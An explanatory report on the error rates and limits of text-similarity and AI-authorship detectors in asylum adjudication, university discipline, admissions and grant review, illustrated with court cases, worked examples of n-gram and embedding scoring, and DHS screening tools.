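# How reliable text-similarity and AI-authorship flags are in high-stakes decisions

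## What the flags are and which decisions they enter

Text-similarity and AI-authorship flags are software outputs that mark a piece of writing as suspect. A similarity flag means the text resembles other people's texts, and an AI-authorship flag means it reads like the output of a language model such as ChatGPT. Asylum agencies, universities and research funders use one or both, and a person can lose protection from persecution, a degree or a grant in the decisions that follow. Both flags measure features of wording, but the decision-maker also wants to know whether the person copied, lied, or let a machine do work that the rules required them to do.

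### Two cases

In May 2011 a man from India applied for asylum in the United States, describing two arrests and beatings by police in his home state. His brother had won asylum in 2009 with an account of two earlier arrests. The Department of Homeland Security pointed out similarities between the brothers' statements. Both misspelled "believe" in the same sentence. His statement also used "we" and "us" for events he testified had happened to him alone, while his brother's account had included a wife. The man answered that both had used the same transcriber. An immigration judge did not believe him and denied the claim, and the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, upheld the denial in *Matter of R-K-K-* (2015). People seem to have compared the statements by eye. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2015 that the asylum agency still relied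 on paper applications and did not capture applicants' written statements electronically, which made it harder to search for patterns across them.

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from a university support program. Turnitin, a commercial checking service, gave it an AI-authorship score of 100%. The professor gave the essay a zero and reported a violation. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which found no AI writing. The university kept the finding and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. In January 2026 the Supreme Court of Nassau County, a New York trial court, annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026).

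### What each flag compares a text with

A similarity score measures how much of a text's wording or meaning matches other texts in a collection. The collection may hold web pages, published papers and earlier student work, or it may hold other applicants' asylum statements. Turnitin's score is the percentage of the submitted document that matches something in the company's own collection. Hao (2026) points out in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, a chapter from the testing organization ETS, that the software can catch copying only if the copied source is in the collection.

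An AI-authorship score is a detector's number or label for how strongly a text resembles AI-generated writing. AI essays often have no close match in any database, as Hao notes, so the detector looks for statistical patterns that separate large samples of human writing from large samples of AI writing. For example, Turnitin says that language models tend to choose highly probable next words, while people do so less consistently.

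The difference matters to anyone who has to answer a flag. In the brothers' case, the judge could compare two statements and the applicant could see which sentences needed explaining, whereas Newby had only a percentage to respond to.

The meaning of the percentage varies by product. According to *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an article on the mathematics of detection, "98% AI-generated" could mean either the probability that the student used AI at some point or the fraction of the text that looks AI-like. Turnitin reports a fraction. Its model scores each sentence between 0 and 1, labels those above a cutoff as AI, and reports their share of all evaluated sentences. A score of 100% therefore means that every evaluated sentence scored above the cutoff, not that AI certainly wrote the essay. GPTZero, another detector, estimates the probabilities that a document is AI-written, human or mixed, then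 reports the most likely label with a confidence rating.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much resemblance counts as suspicious, and also how the software will err. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent texts that the software flags. The false-negative rate is the share of texts of the kind sought that it fails to flag. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write the two as conditional probabilities, where s is the score, τ the threshold, and y the true origin of the text (1 for AI, 0 for human):

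FPR(τ) = Pr[s ≥ τ | y = 0]

FNR(τ) = Pr[s < τ | y = 1]

As an illustration, suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector, 800 written by people and 200 by AI.

| Threshold | Human essays flagged (of 800) | False-positive rate | AI essays missed (of 200) | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 5% | 10 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 2% | 30 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.5% | 70 | 35% |

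Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 means that 36 fewer human essays are wrongly flagged and 60 more AI essays are missed. No threshold in the table eliminates both errors, because the scores overlap. Some human prose scores 0.8, and some AI prose scores 0.4. The false-positive rate is the share of the 800 human essays that are flagged. This differs from the share of flagged essays that people wrote, which also depends on how many of the 1,000 essays came from AI.

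Real detectors show the same trade-off, though the error rates of some barely change with the threshold. Jabarian and Imas raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 on a set of 1,992 human passages and their AI counterparts. For the detector OriginalityAI, the false-positive rate fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, while misses on text by the model Claude Opus 4 rose from 30% to 42%. GPTZero's false-positive rate stayed at 0.71% and its misses barely changed, which suggests that most of its scores are close to 0 or 1. Jabarian and Imas advise a low threshold where missed AI text does more damage and a high one where false accusations do.

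Turnitin also applies thresholds where a user might not look for them, one to each sentence and another to the whole document. According to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide, Turnitin has shown document scores under 20% only as an asterisk since July 2024, to avoid false positives. The company aims for a false-positive rate under 1% and accepts that it will miss some AI writing as a result. In its own example, a document that it scores at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

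Choosing which labels count as a flag also sets a threshold. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on applications to a US master's program in public policy, including three years of applications that predate the spread of ChatGPT. When they counted only high-confidence "AI" labels, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.8% of those earlier applicants. When they also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence labels, it flagged 5% to 7%, depending on the year. Each applicant submitted several essays, and one flagged essay was enough to flag the applicant. Under the strict setting, the error rate per essay was only 0.1% to 0.3%. A vendor's per-text error rate therefore understates the risk to a person who submits several texts.

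### Why the test texts predate ChatGPT

Measuring either error rate requires knowing how each text was produced. This is rarely known for real essays and statements, because a finished text contains no record of how it was written and people who broke a rule have reason to keep quiet. Isley and colleagues could not estimate a false-negative rate from nearly 7,500 applications because they did not know which applicants had used generative AI, even though the later applicants had signed attestations that they had not.

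Researchers can estimate a detector's false-positive rate by testing it on texts written before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Few people had easy access to a fluent text generator before then, so an AI flag on an older text is almost certainly an error, and the share of older texts flagged is a fair measure of the rate. Turnitin reports testing each new model on more than 700,000 academic papers from before the release. Jabarian and Imas took their human passages from before 2020. Epoch AI, a research organization, used 495 passages by 99 authors from before 2022. Isley and colleagues could use texts from as late as the 2022 admissions round because its deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release.

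*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why a text's date matters when interpreting a flag. The researchers ran abstracts of scholarly articles through two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, at a threshold of 0.5. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015. Of the 336 abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The researchers call these later figures "flag rates" rather than false positives because some of the scholars may have used AI. It is impossible to tell from the abstracts alone how much of the rise is AI use and how much is error.

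Old text is an imperfect stand-in for the text that institutions now screen. A false-flag rate from one collection may not hold for another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of a benchmark's human text, then measured higher rates on web pages from before 2022. Language models already existed in those years, so a few of the flags may have been right, which would make the measured rate slightly too high. Old texts also lack the AI translation and grammar correction that many honest writers now use, so a clean result on them is weak evidence about such writers.

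A text's date doesn't help measure false negatives, so researchers generate AI text themselves, and the miss rate they find depends on the prompt. Epoch AI found that three detectors missed at most 1% of passages generated from a short, plain prompt, but 10% to 18% when the models were given five samples of a real author's prose to imitate.

The age of an asylum statement doesn't show whether a similarity flag is correct, because a statement from 2010 could be copied or honest. Criminal cases provide some examples of known fraud, but fewer than the number of applicants involved might suggest. GAO described a New York investigation that had led to charges against 30 people by March 2014. The asylum agency had granted asylum to 829 applicants associated with the charged attorneys and preparers, and the immigration courts had granted it to another 3,709. An applicant's association with a charged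 attorney or preparer does not establish that the applicant's statement was false.

### Where the flags are used, for screening or as proof

The harm from a false positive depends on what the institution does with the flag. In screening, the flag prompts a person to examine the case, and the decision is based on what that person finds. A flag serves as proof when it is itself a reason for the decision. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the rest of the file would support the same outcome without the flag. The US Office of Management and Budget makes a related distinction for federal agencies, classing an AI system as "high impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

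Asylum applicants have the most to lose, since a refusal can end in removal to the country they fled. US Citizenship and Immigration Services uses software to screen applicants' narratives for similar language. Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* says the current tool highlights patterns for officers and makes no determinations. Under *Matter of R-K-K-*, however, an immigration judge may rely on similarities between statements as part of an adverse credibility finding (a ruling that the applicant is not believed), so the matching sentences that first drew an officer's attention can later become evidence.

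In university discipline, a student can lose a grade, a clean record or their place at the university. Turnitin warns instructors not to use its AI percentage as the sole basis for action, in effect asking them to treat it as screening. Adelphi student Orion Newby's professor concluded from a 100% score that AI had produced his essay, and the professor's report led to the sanction. According to the family's account in CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, a second alleged offense could have meant expulsion.

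Admissions offices can penalize suspected AI use without any software. In the 2025 round that Isley and colleagues studied, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labeled AI-written with high confidence, against the program's rules. The admissions office ran no detector, but in the two previous rounds each such essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for about 400 features of the application. In an experiment, officers also gave lower ratings to essays they believed AI had written. Differences that the researchers could not measure may account for some of the admissions gap, but an applicant whose essay was suspected had no flag to contest. Makers of standardized tests have gone further in using software. Hao describes a tool that compares test-takers' essays with a pool of AI essays on the same question, in effect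 a similarity search for AI text.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) said in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, that it was concerned because AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 grant applications in a single round. The agency said it would continue to use detection technology to identify AI-generated applications. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, if NIH detects AI content after making an award, it may disallow costs, withhold future awards, suspend or terminate the grant, and refer the matter to the Office of Research Integrity. NIH would be using the flag as a lead if it made a referral, since that office still has to assess whether misconduct occurred, but as proof if it withheld money because of the flag.

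There is less evidence on hiring. Jabarian and Imas included 192 résumés in their tests of detectors and list job boards as one place where detection would be useful, but they did not study employers. An applicant screened out by a detector loses a chance at the job and may never learn why.

People can come to treat a screening flag as proof without ever deciding to. The US Department of Homeland Security has classed some of its AI tools as having no impact on rights because a person reviews the output. Just Security, a law and policy publication, objects that people tend to defer to automated outputs, and that the information may still be used in an investigation or prosecution. AI-authorship flags are especially likely to be treated as proof, because a reviewer who opens the file may find only the essay and the score.

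Due process is the procedure an institution owes a person before it takes something important from them, chiefly notice of the case against them and a chance to answer it. With an AI-authorship flag, even notice can depend on the accuser's willingness to share the evidence. Turnitin shows its AI report to instructors and administrators, and a student sees it only if an instructor downloads and shares a copy.

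## How text-similarity systems find matches

Text-similarity software splits each text into small pieces and calculates the share that match. Older methods compare the words themselves. Newer ones convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they can also match texts with almost no wording in common. The choice of method matters in an asylum case because two people who suffered the same kind of attack will describe similar events even if neither has seen the other's statement.

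### Counting shared word sequences

The usual piece is an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. Software generally converts the text to lower case and strips the punctuation first, so that "Police," and "police" count as the same word. Take two invented sentences from separate asylum statements:

- A: The police came to my house at night and beat me with sticks.
- B: The police came to my shop at night and beat me with belts.

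Each sentence has 13 words and therefore 11 three-word sequences. Seven of these appear in both sentences: "the police came", "police came to", "came to my", "at night and", "night and beat", "and beat me" and "beat me with". The other four in each sentence contain a word that differs.

The Jaccard measure, named after the botanist Paul Jaccard, turns this count into a score between 0 and 1. It divides the number of sequences the two texts share by the number of different sequences in both texts together:

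J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here the two sentences contain 11 + 11 − 7 = 15 different sequences, so the score is 7/15, or 0.47. The result depends heavily on the length of the sequences:

| Words per sequence | Sequences in each sentence | Shared | Different sequences in total | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | 15 | 0.47 |
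| 5 | 9 | 3 | 15 | 0.20 |

Short sequences produce many accidental matches, since many statements contain "to my" or "at night". Long sequences rarely match by accident, but a small edit breaks more of them. Replacing "house" with "shop" breaks three three-word sequences and five five-word ones. Someone who copies a statement and changes every fourth or fifth word can therefore escape a system that looks only for long exact matches.

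The Jaccard measure also understates copying between texts of different lengths. Suppose a short statement with 300 distinct sequences reappears in full inside a longer one with 3,000. The Jaccard score is only 300/3,000, or 0.10, although the longer text contains every word of the shorter one. A related measure, containment, divides the number of shared sequences by the number in one chosen text, which gives 1.0 for the short statement. An officer could therefore see the same two files reported as "10% similar" or "100% contained", depending on the measure.

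### Fingerprints for large collections

Comparing each new text in full with every document in a university's or agency's collection would take too long, so the software can compare fingerprints instead. It passes each n-gram in a document through a hash function, a formula that turns text into a number and always gives the same number for the same text. It keeps a small selection of these numbers as the document's fingerprint, along with an index of the documents in which each number occurs. When a new text arrives, the software computes its fingerprint and looks up the numbers in the index to find documents that share them.

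The software has to select the same n-grams from a shared passage in both documents. If it kept every tenth n-gram, one extra word at the start of a copied text would shift the count, and two identical passages might have no stored number in common. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) gave a rule that avoids this problem. The software slides a window along the list of hash numbers and keeps the smallest number in each window. Identical passages contain identical windows, so they yield the same selections wherever they sit in the document. If each n-gram has k words and each window covers w n-grams, the rule catches every shared run of at least w + k − 1 words. With five-word n-grams and a window of four, it catches every shared run of eight or more words, may or may not catch runs of five to seven, and ignores anything shorter.

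Fingerprints can also estimate the Jaccard score without the full texts, as Broder showed in *On the Resemblance and Containment of Documents* (1997). A hash function in effect puts all the n-grams from two documents in random order, so each is equally likely to come first. The two documents have the same first n-gram exactly when the one that comes first overall appears in both. The probability of this is the number of shared n-grams divided by the total number of different n-grams, which is the Jaccard score. Software can repeat the comparison with, say, 200 hash functions and use the share of agreements as the estimate. For sentences A and B, it would find about 93 agreements, and the estimate would usually fall within 0.07 of the true 0.47.

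Anyone can check an exact match by reading the two texts side by side. Mistakes about whether the overlap exists are rare and easy to correct. When an exact-match flag misleads, someone has usually drawn the wrong conclusion about why the words are the same.

### Embeddings and similar meaning

Consider a third invented sentence:

- C: Officers raided our home after dark and struck me repeatedly with batons.

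It describes nearly the same event as sentence A, but the two share only the words "and", "me" and "with". They have no two-word or three-word sequence in common, so their Jaccard score on three-word sequences is 0.

Sentence embeddings are designed to match sentences that have similar meanings but different wording. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network produces for a sentence. Developers commonly train the network on pairs of sentences labeled as similar or different in meaning, adjusting it until similar sentences get similar lists. After training, two sentences tend to get similar lists even if one uses "police" and "beat" where the other uses "officers" and "struck".

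Software then compares two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. In an invented example with lists of three numbers, sentence A becomes (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and sentence C becomes (0.7, 0.6, 0.2). The top of the fraction is 0.56 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.88, the bottom is about 0.895, and the similarity is 0.98. A sentence about the applicant's job as a teacher might become (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), which has a similarity of 0.31 with sentence A.

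Embeddings are practical for large collections because the network processes each sentence once and the later comparisons are simple arithmetic. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) reported in *Sentence-BERT* that an earlier method, which fed every pair of sentences through the network, took about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, while theirs took about five seconds.

Embeddings compare meaning, which helps them catch a copyist who rewords but also makes their scores hard to interpret. Sentences A and C would score high if one applicant had paraphrased the other, but also if police had raided two homes in the same district on the same night, or if two strangers had lived through the same common form of abuse. Asylum law also requires applicants to describe persecution or a well-founded fear of it, which makes honest statements more likely to cover the same subjects.

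Embeddings can also obscure details that matter to a claim. A sentence and its denial often get similar lists of numbers, as do two sentences that differ only in a date or a place name. Scores also depend on the network, so a pair of texts with a cosine similarity of 0.85 in one might get 0.65 in another, and a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the content is the same. An agency that uses embeddings therefore needs to set its threshold by testing on the kind of text it screens, with examples of both copied and independent accounts.

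### What a percentage includes

Commercial checkers usually join neighboring matches into passages, count the matched words and divide by the length of the document. The percentage includes any text that matches, whatever the reason. A properly cited quotation counts unless someone excludes it, and so do titles in a bibliography, form questions that the writer copied above the answers, and a profession's standard phrases.

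Suppose a 1,000-word asylum statement has 250 matching words:

| Matching text | Words |
|---|---|
| Questions repeated from the application form | 120 |
| A quotation from a human rights report | 60 |
| Legal phrases such as "well-founded fear of persecution" | 40 |
| Sentences that also appear in another applicant's account | 30 |

The software reports a 25% match, but only 30 words, or 3% of the statement, have anything to do with copying another person's story. Those 30 words could describe the central event, so neither a low nor a high percentage is enough to decide whether the story was copied. In *Matter of R-K-K-*, the case of the two brothers, one of the noted similarities was a single misspelled word, which would barely affect a percentage.

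Software can reduce the noise by excluding some categories of text or by giving more weight to rare phrases. Turnitin lets instructors leave out quotations, bibliographies and matches below a chosen length, so the same essay can get different scores under different settings. A common weighting formula takes the logarithm of the number of documents in the collection divided by the number that contain the phrase. In a collection of 100,000 statements, a phrase found in half of them gets a weight of 0.3 (using base-10 logarithms), and one found in only two gets 4.7. This reduces the influence of boilerplate, but a rare phrase can still have an ordinary explanation, such as a translator's habit.

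### Tests of plagiarism checkers

The best-known independent comparison is *Testing of support tools for plagiarism detection* (2020) by Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues. Researchers from seven countries tested 15 web-based systems on documents in eight languages. They built the documents themselves, so they knew where each passage came from. Some documents drew on one source and others on several. The team copied some passages word for word, replaced words with synonyms in others, and paraphrased or translated the rest. They also included original texts to check for false matches.

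The systems found some of the plagiarism, but none found all of it, and they sometimes flagged original material. They detected verbatim copying better than paraphrase, and translated text was especially hard to detect. Foltýnek and colleagues concluded that such software can help a person look for plagiarism but can't determine whether it occurred.

The test is six years old, and the products have changed since. Embeddings are widely available and should help detect paraphrased and translated copying, though not when the copied source is missing from the collection. The results are also limited evidence of how a similarity tool would perform on asylum statements, because much of the copied material in the test came from public web sources, whereas an asylum tool compares private narratives with one another.

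Checks of application essays are a somewhat closer comparison, since many people are answering the same question about their own lives. In *Plagiarism in Residency Application Essays*, Segal, Gelfand and colleagues (2010) ran software on 4,975 essays that doctors had submitted to training programs at a Boston hospital. They compared the essays with web pages, published works and earlier applications, and treated a match of more than 10% as evidence of plagiarism. They flagged 5.2% of the essays, with a higher share among international applicants, but these figures don't show how many of the flags were wrong.

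In 2007 UCAS, the body that handles applications to British universities, reported that a check of about 50,000 personal statements had found 234 in which the applicant described burning holes in a pair of pyjamas while experimenting with a chemistry set on their eighth birthday. The story came from a sample statement on a website. The matches were persuasive evidence of copying because the accident was too odd to have happened to 234 applicants. Matches between 234 statements that described an early love of science would have shown very little.

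An asylum statement can fall anywhere between these two examples. Police beatings at night are common in some countries, so two applicants may both describe one by chance. If both list the same unusual injuries in the same order and the same words, the match is much harder to attribute to chance, though it may still have an innocent cause, such as a shared interpreter.

### Asylum Text Analytics

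US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides asylum claims from people who are not in removal proceedings, announced a tool called Asylum Text Analytics in August 2022, according to a critique on the blog Talking Politics (2023). The *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, a public list of AI systems kept by USCIS's parent department, DHS, describes how the tool works. It scans "the digitized narrative sections" of applications for asylum and for withholding of removal, a related protection against deportation, for "common language patterns" that could identify "plagiarism-based fraud". An archived copy of the list, printed in January 2025, placed the tool in the "Operation and Maintenance" stage, which follows development.

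The entry lists natural language processing, machine learning, clustering and "data graphing" as the techniques, but doesn't specify whether the software compares exact wording, embeddings or both. Clustering and graphing suggest that it looks for groups of similar statements as well as pairs. A typical system of this kind treats each statement as a point, links two points when their similarity passes a threshold, and searches for clusters of linked points. A preparer who sold one false story to 40 clients would show up as a dense cluster, but a preparer who used the same template for 40 true stories might too.

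The phrase "plagiarism-based fraud" implies that shared language is a sign of a false story. Mijente's advocacy report *Automating Deportation* (2024) objects that USCIS has not explained how the tool would distinguish an ordinary application from one whose common language amounts to fraud. It also says the agency has not disclosed the tool's training data and does not tell applicants when the tool contributed to a negative decision.

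Other entries in the same inventory show what DHS could have included. For a tool that checks fingerprint quality, DHS reports that even a simple model would catch 98% of the submissions that the FBI would reject, but would require retaking prints in 11% of encounters. Readers can use those two figures to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile. For a cybersecurity tool that looks for personal information, DHS says that analysts confirm or reject the finding for each flagged submission. The entry for Asylum Text Analytics has no error rate and no description of human review, although a mistake there could do far more harm than having to retake fingerprints.

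Outside accounts sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. Browning (2025), in *The Automation of Deportation*, writes that the tool analyzes millions of applications to determine which ones it deems fraudulent. The inventory describes a search for patterns and does not say that the software determines whether any application is fraudulent. Browning and Mijente also cite a remark by USCIS's chief technology officer that the agency's technology flags "when applicants' stories don't align", and they take it to mean that the tool compares applicants with one another. Asylum Text Analytics probably does, since it searches for common language, but the remark is weak evidence for this. The article Browning cites for it dates from April 2021, 16 months before the tool's announcement, and stories that "don't align" sound more like inconsistent accounts than accounts that match too closely.

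Critics have also warned about bias against people with limited English. A letter from the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) says that tools for detecting fraud or plagiarism consistently misclassify writing by non-native speakers as fraudulent. Mijente makes the same claim and attributes it to research in education. The wording closely resembles the findings of a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, which tested AI-authorship detectors. Those detectors work differently from tools that search for matching text, so their error rates may not apply to text-matching tools.

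There are still good reasons to expect trouble for these applicants. All asylum applications must be in English, and many asylum seekers have no lawyer. In Refugees International's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information*, Yael Schacher, a director at the group, points out that a common language pattern may come from someone without a lawyer doing their best to complete a form in a foreign language. A person with a small English vocabulary has fewer ways to describe an arrest and is more likely to borrow phrases from a model or a helper. Testing could show how often this leads to a flag if it used asylum narratives and reported results separately for applicants with and without lawyers.

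### The Sentence Similarity Model

A later DHS inventory lists the Text Analytics Data Science Sentence Similarity Model, or DHS-130. USCIS's Refugee, Asylum and International Operations Directorate, which includes the Asylum Division, uses the tool, according to Alma, a company that manages immigration applications for employers. The inventory indicates that the tool applies to humanitarian programs and gives no sign that USCIS uses it for employment-based cases.

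The tool's name suggests that it uses sentence embeddings, since "sentence similarity" is the standard term for the task they perform. If so, it could link applicants who describe similar events in different words, and an officer would need to know whether a flag was based on copied sentences or on similar meaning. The published description doesn't make clear whether the tool works this way, or whether DHS-130 replaced Asylum Text Analytics, was developed from it or runs alongside it.

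DHS-130 also has a broader stated purpose than the 2022 tool, which searched for plagiarism-based fraud. It is meant to help officers find patterns that may indicate fraud, national security concerns or risks to public safety. Similar wording alone seems unlikely to indicate a security threat unless it connects an applicant to a group of people the agency already suspects. An honest applicant could then come under suspicion because of what someone else in the group had done.

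The account of DHS-130 is more explicit about human review than the older entry. DHS says officers make all final decisions on benefits, and Alma says they "may review" the patterns the model finds. These accounts leave unclear whether the officer sees the matching passages or only an alert, whether the officer must read the other applicant's file, and whether the person flagged gets a chance to explain.

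For decades, people who applied to USCIS for asylum had a right to an interview, where an officer could ask about a suspicious passage. An interim rule of July 28, 2026 removed that right. In a comment opposing the rule, MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organization, says it allows officers to refer certain applicants to immigration court for removal proceedings without interviewing them or deciding whether they qualify for asylum. MALDEF also objects that the rule lets officers assess credibility from the paper application alone. Referred applicants can still present their case to an immigration judge. But if a similarity flag contributes to the referral, the first human review may consist of an officer reading text that the software has already marked.

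### The lawsuit over the tool's records

In December 2022, Refugees International filed a Freedom of Information Act request for US government records on Asylum Text Analytics. It asked how the agency had trained the software to detect fraud, how officers used the software's reports when deciding claims, and how the software affected different groups of applicants, particularly people without lawyers and people who don't speak English. Knowing how officers used the reports would show whether they treated a flag as a lead to investigate or as proof of fraud.

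Two years later the group sued. By its account, the only public information on how USCIS used the tool was in a privacy assessment of the application that ran it, and DHS had listed the tool inconsistently in its inventories. USCIS had not said which asylum applications the tool had screened. Law360's case page, *Refugees International v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2024), lists the filing date as December 20, 2024, the court as the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the judge as Ana C. Reyes. The page shows no ruling or settlement, and there appears to be no public report of how the case ended or of any records it produced.

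Neither tool appears to have a published error rate. USCIS could partly measure one without knowing which asylum stories are true. It could have trained reviewers read both statements in full for a random sample of flagged pairs, then report how many pairs contained substantial copied text and how many shared only form language, legal phrases or a similar kind of event. It could also plant altered copies of old statements in the collection and count how many the software missed. These tests would show how well the software finds the resemblances it is supposed to find, but not how many flagged applicants had lied.

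## Innocent reasons for similar texts: shared templates, preparers, interpreters and writing tools

Reviewers who read a flagged pair of statements in full can confirm that the wording matches, but they still have to work out why. Often the writers had a common source, meaning a template, preparer, interpreter or writing tool. A preparer is anyone who writes or fills in an application for someone else, such as a lawyer, a paid consultant or a relative with better English. People can use a common source honestly or dishonestly, and the matching words alone rarely show which.

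### Five explanations for two similar statements

Two asylum statements can resemble each other for at least five reasons:

- Copying: one applicant took the other's story.
- Invention: a preparer made up both stories.
- Shared wording: an honest preparer or interpreter put two true accounts into the same words.
- Template: both applicants wrote true facts around the same fixed sentences.
- Similar events: both people suffered the same kind of persecution, or the same attack.

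US asylum officers have learned a similar list in training. According to RAIO's *Credibility* (2016), a module from USCIS's Refugee, Asylum and International Operations Directorate, claims may be alike because a country's authorities persecute many people in the same way, because others copied one person's genuine claim, or because unrelated applicants got a fabricated claim from the same source. The module also lists four innocent explanations from a 2007 federal appeals court decision: a template filled with true information, a preparer with a rigid style, someone else's plagiarism of the applicant's true statement, and formulaic translation. Officers may not disbelieve an applicant solely because the application is identical to another, but they may look more closely at the claim. Training slides from the Executive Office for Immigration Review (2018), which runs the immigration courts,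 list "boilerplate claims" among the common ways of committing fraud.

Each explanation predicts something different about the two texts:

| Explanation | Names and dates | Odd details | Repeated mistakes | Sentence order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The copier changes most of them but may miss a few | Carry over, even where they don't fit | Carry over with the text | The same |
| Invention | Fit each client's papers | Recur among the preparer's clients | Recur among the preparer's clients | Follows a stock plot |
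| Shared wording | Belong to each person | Belong to each person | Recur among the preparer's or interpreter's clients | Often the same, because the preparer asks the same questions |
| Template | Belong to each person | Belong to each person | Occur only in the fixed sentences | The same in the fixed sentences |
| Similar events | Differ, unless both describe one event | Differ, unless both people saw the same thing | Only common errors, by chance | Follows the events and otherwise differs |

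Similar events are the easiest explanation to rule out. Two victims of the same police unit may both describe a night raid and a beating, but they have no reason to make the same unusual spelling mistake. RAIO reminds officers that even people who lived through an attack together will probably remember different details. Two independent accounts of one raid should therefore agree on the date and the street but differ in what each person noticed. US courts also distinguish similar events from similar wording.

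Copying is easiest to recognize when the copier fails to change a detail, such as a reference to a wife in an unmarried man's statement. Even then, the match doesn't show who copied whom. Someone else may have copied the true story of the applicant being interviewed. Filing dates may not reveal the original either, because a statement can circulate for years before its author files it.

Accounts a preparer invented and true accounts a preparer put in the same words are the hardest to tell apart, because one person wrote the texts in both cases. The best clue is whether the odd details are specific to each client. If 30 clients of one preparer all mention a guard who hummed while he beat them, the preparer may well have made him up, unless they were all in the same prison. If each client describes something different and unusual in the same stiff English, the preparer probably just has a limited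 style, though an inventive preparer could still supply each client with a new detail.

An interview can reveal more than the text. In its module, RAIO suggests asking for details that the statement leaves out and asking about events out of order, because someone who has memorized a false story may know it only in sequence. But RAIO warns that truthful people may also become confused if they are nervous or traumatized.

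More than one explanation can apply to the same account. Refugees who have spent years in camps may have heard that certain stories "work", according to RAIO, but this doesn't mean that a particular applicant did not suffer the harm they describe. Someone with a true claim might leave out its unusual parts and tell it in the familiar way, which would make it look like a stock story.

### One pair of statements

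Consider two invented statements, filed a year apart by men who say they have never met:

- D: On 14 March 2019 four police officers came to my shop. They said I am supporter of the opposition. They beat my legs with a cricket bat and broke my left knee. I recieved treatment at the clinic for six days. After this incident I am living in fear of my life.
- E: On 2 August 2020 two police officers came to my house. They said I am supporter of the opposition. They beat my back with a hose and took my brother's motorcycle. I recieved treatment at the clinic for two days. After this incident I am living in fear of my life.

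Forty of the 51 words in E's statement appear in the same order in D's, so most similarity software would probably flag the pair. Both statements also contain the misspelling "recieved", omit "a" before "supporter" and end with the same sentence, so similar events are a poor explanation for the overlap.

A template would explain the match well if it had fixed sentences with a blank for the number of days in the clinic. An interpreter who renders every account of medical care in the same phrase would also explain it well. Copying is less likely, because E's statement doesn't mention the shop, the bat or the knee from D's, and nothing in D's corresponds to E's motorcycle. A copier would have had to replace every fact while keeping a spelling mistake. A preparer could still have invented different facts for each client.

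An officer could find out who prepared the two statements and search that person's other files for the phrase "recieved treatment at the clinic". If it appears in 50 files about unrelated events, it is probably the preparer's habit, which would make copying between D and E less likely. But the habit wouldn't show whether the preparer was honest, because people who invent stories also repeat phrases. Clinic records or proof that the brother owned a motorcycle would help more.

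Suppose E's statement also includes the sentence "My left knee still hurts in cold weather." E said that the police beat his back, and it was D who described a knee injury, so copying becomes much more likely. An honest preparer could still have typed E's statement over D's file and forgotten to delete a line. E might also have hurt his knee on another occasion, which a doctor could check.

The brothers' statements in *Matter of R-K-K-* raise the same problem. A shared transcriber could easily explain the misspelling of "believe" in both. It would explain the second brother's "we" and "us" only if the transcriber had worked from the first brother's text or tended to write "we" for "I".

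### The New York prosecutions

Similar texts can be a sign of fraud, because some preparers have sold stock stories to many clients. By March 2014, 30 people, eight of them attorneys, had been charged in a New York investigation called Operation Fiction Writer. GAO's *Asylum* (2015) reports that the allegations generally involved fraudulent applications, which often claimed forced abortion under China's family planning policy, persecution for Christian beliefs, or political or ideological persecution, typically as a member of China's Democratic Party or a follower of Falun Gong.

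In *Two Lawyers And Office Worker Convicted Of Immigration Fraud Offenses* (2014), the U.S. Department of Justice announced three convictions after a 19-day trial and said that 27 other people had already been convicted in the scheme. According to court documents quoted in Christianity Today's *Fraud Network for Chinese Asylum Seekers Exposed in NYC*, the firms assigned clients to "story writers", who drafted false accounts. If a client was to pose as a Christian, a church employee taught them the basics of the faith for a fee.

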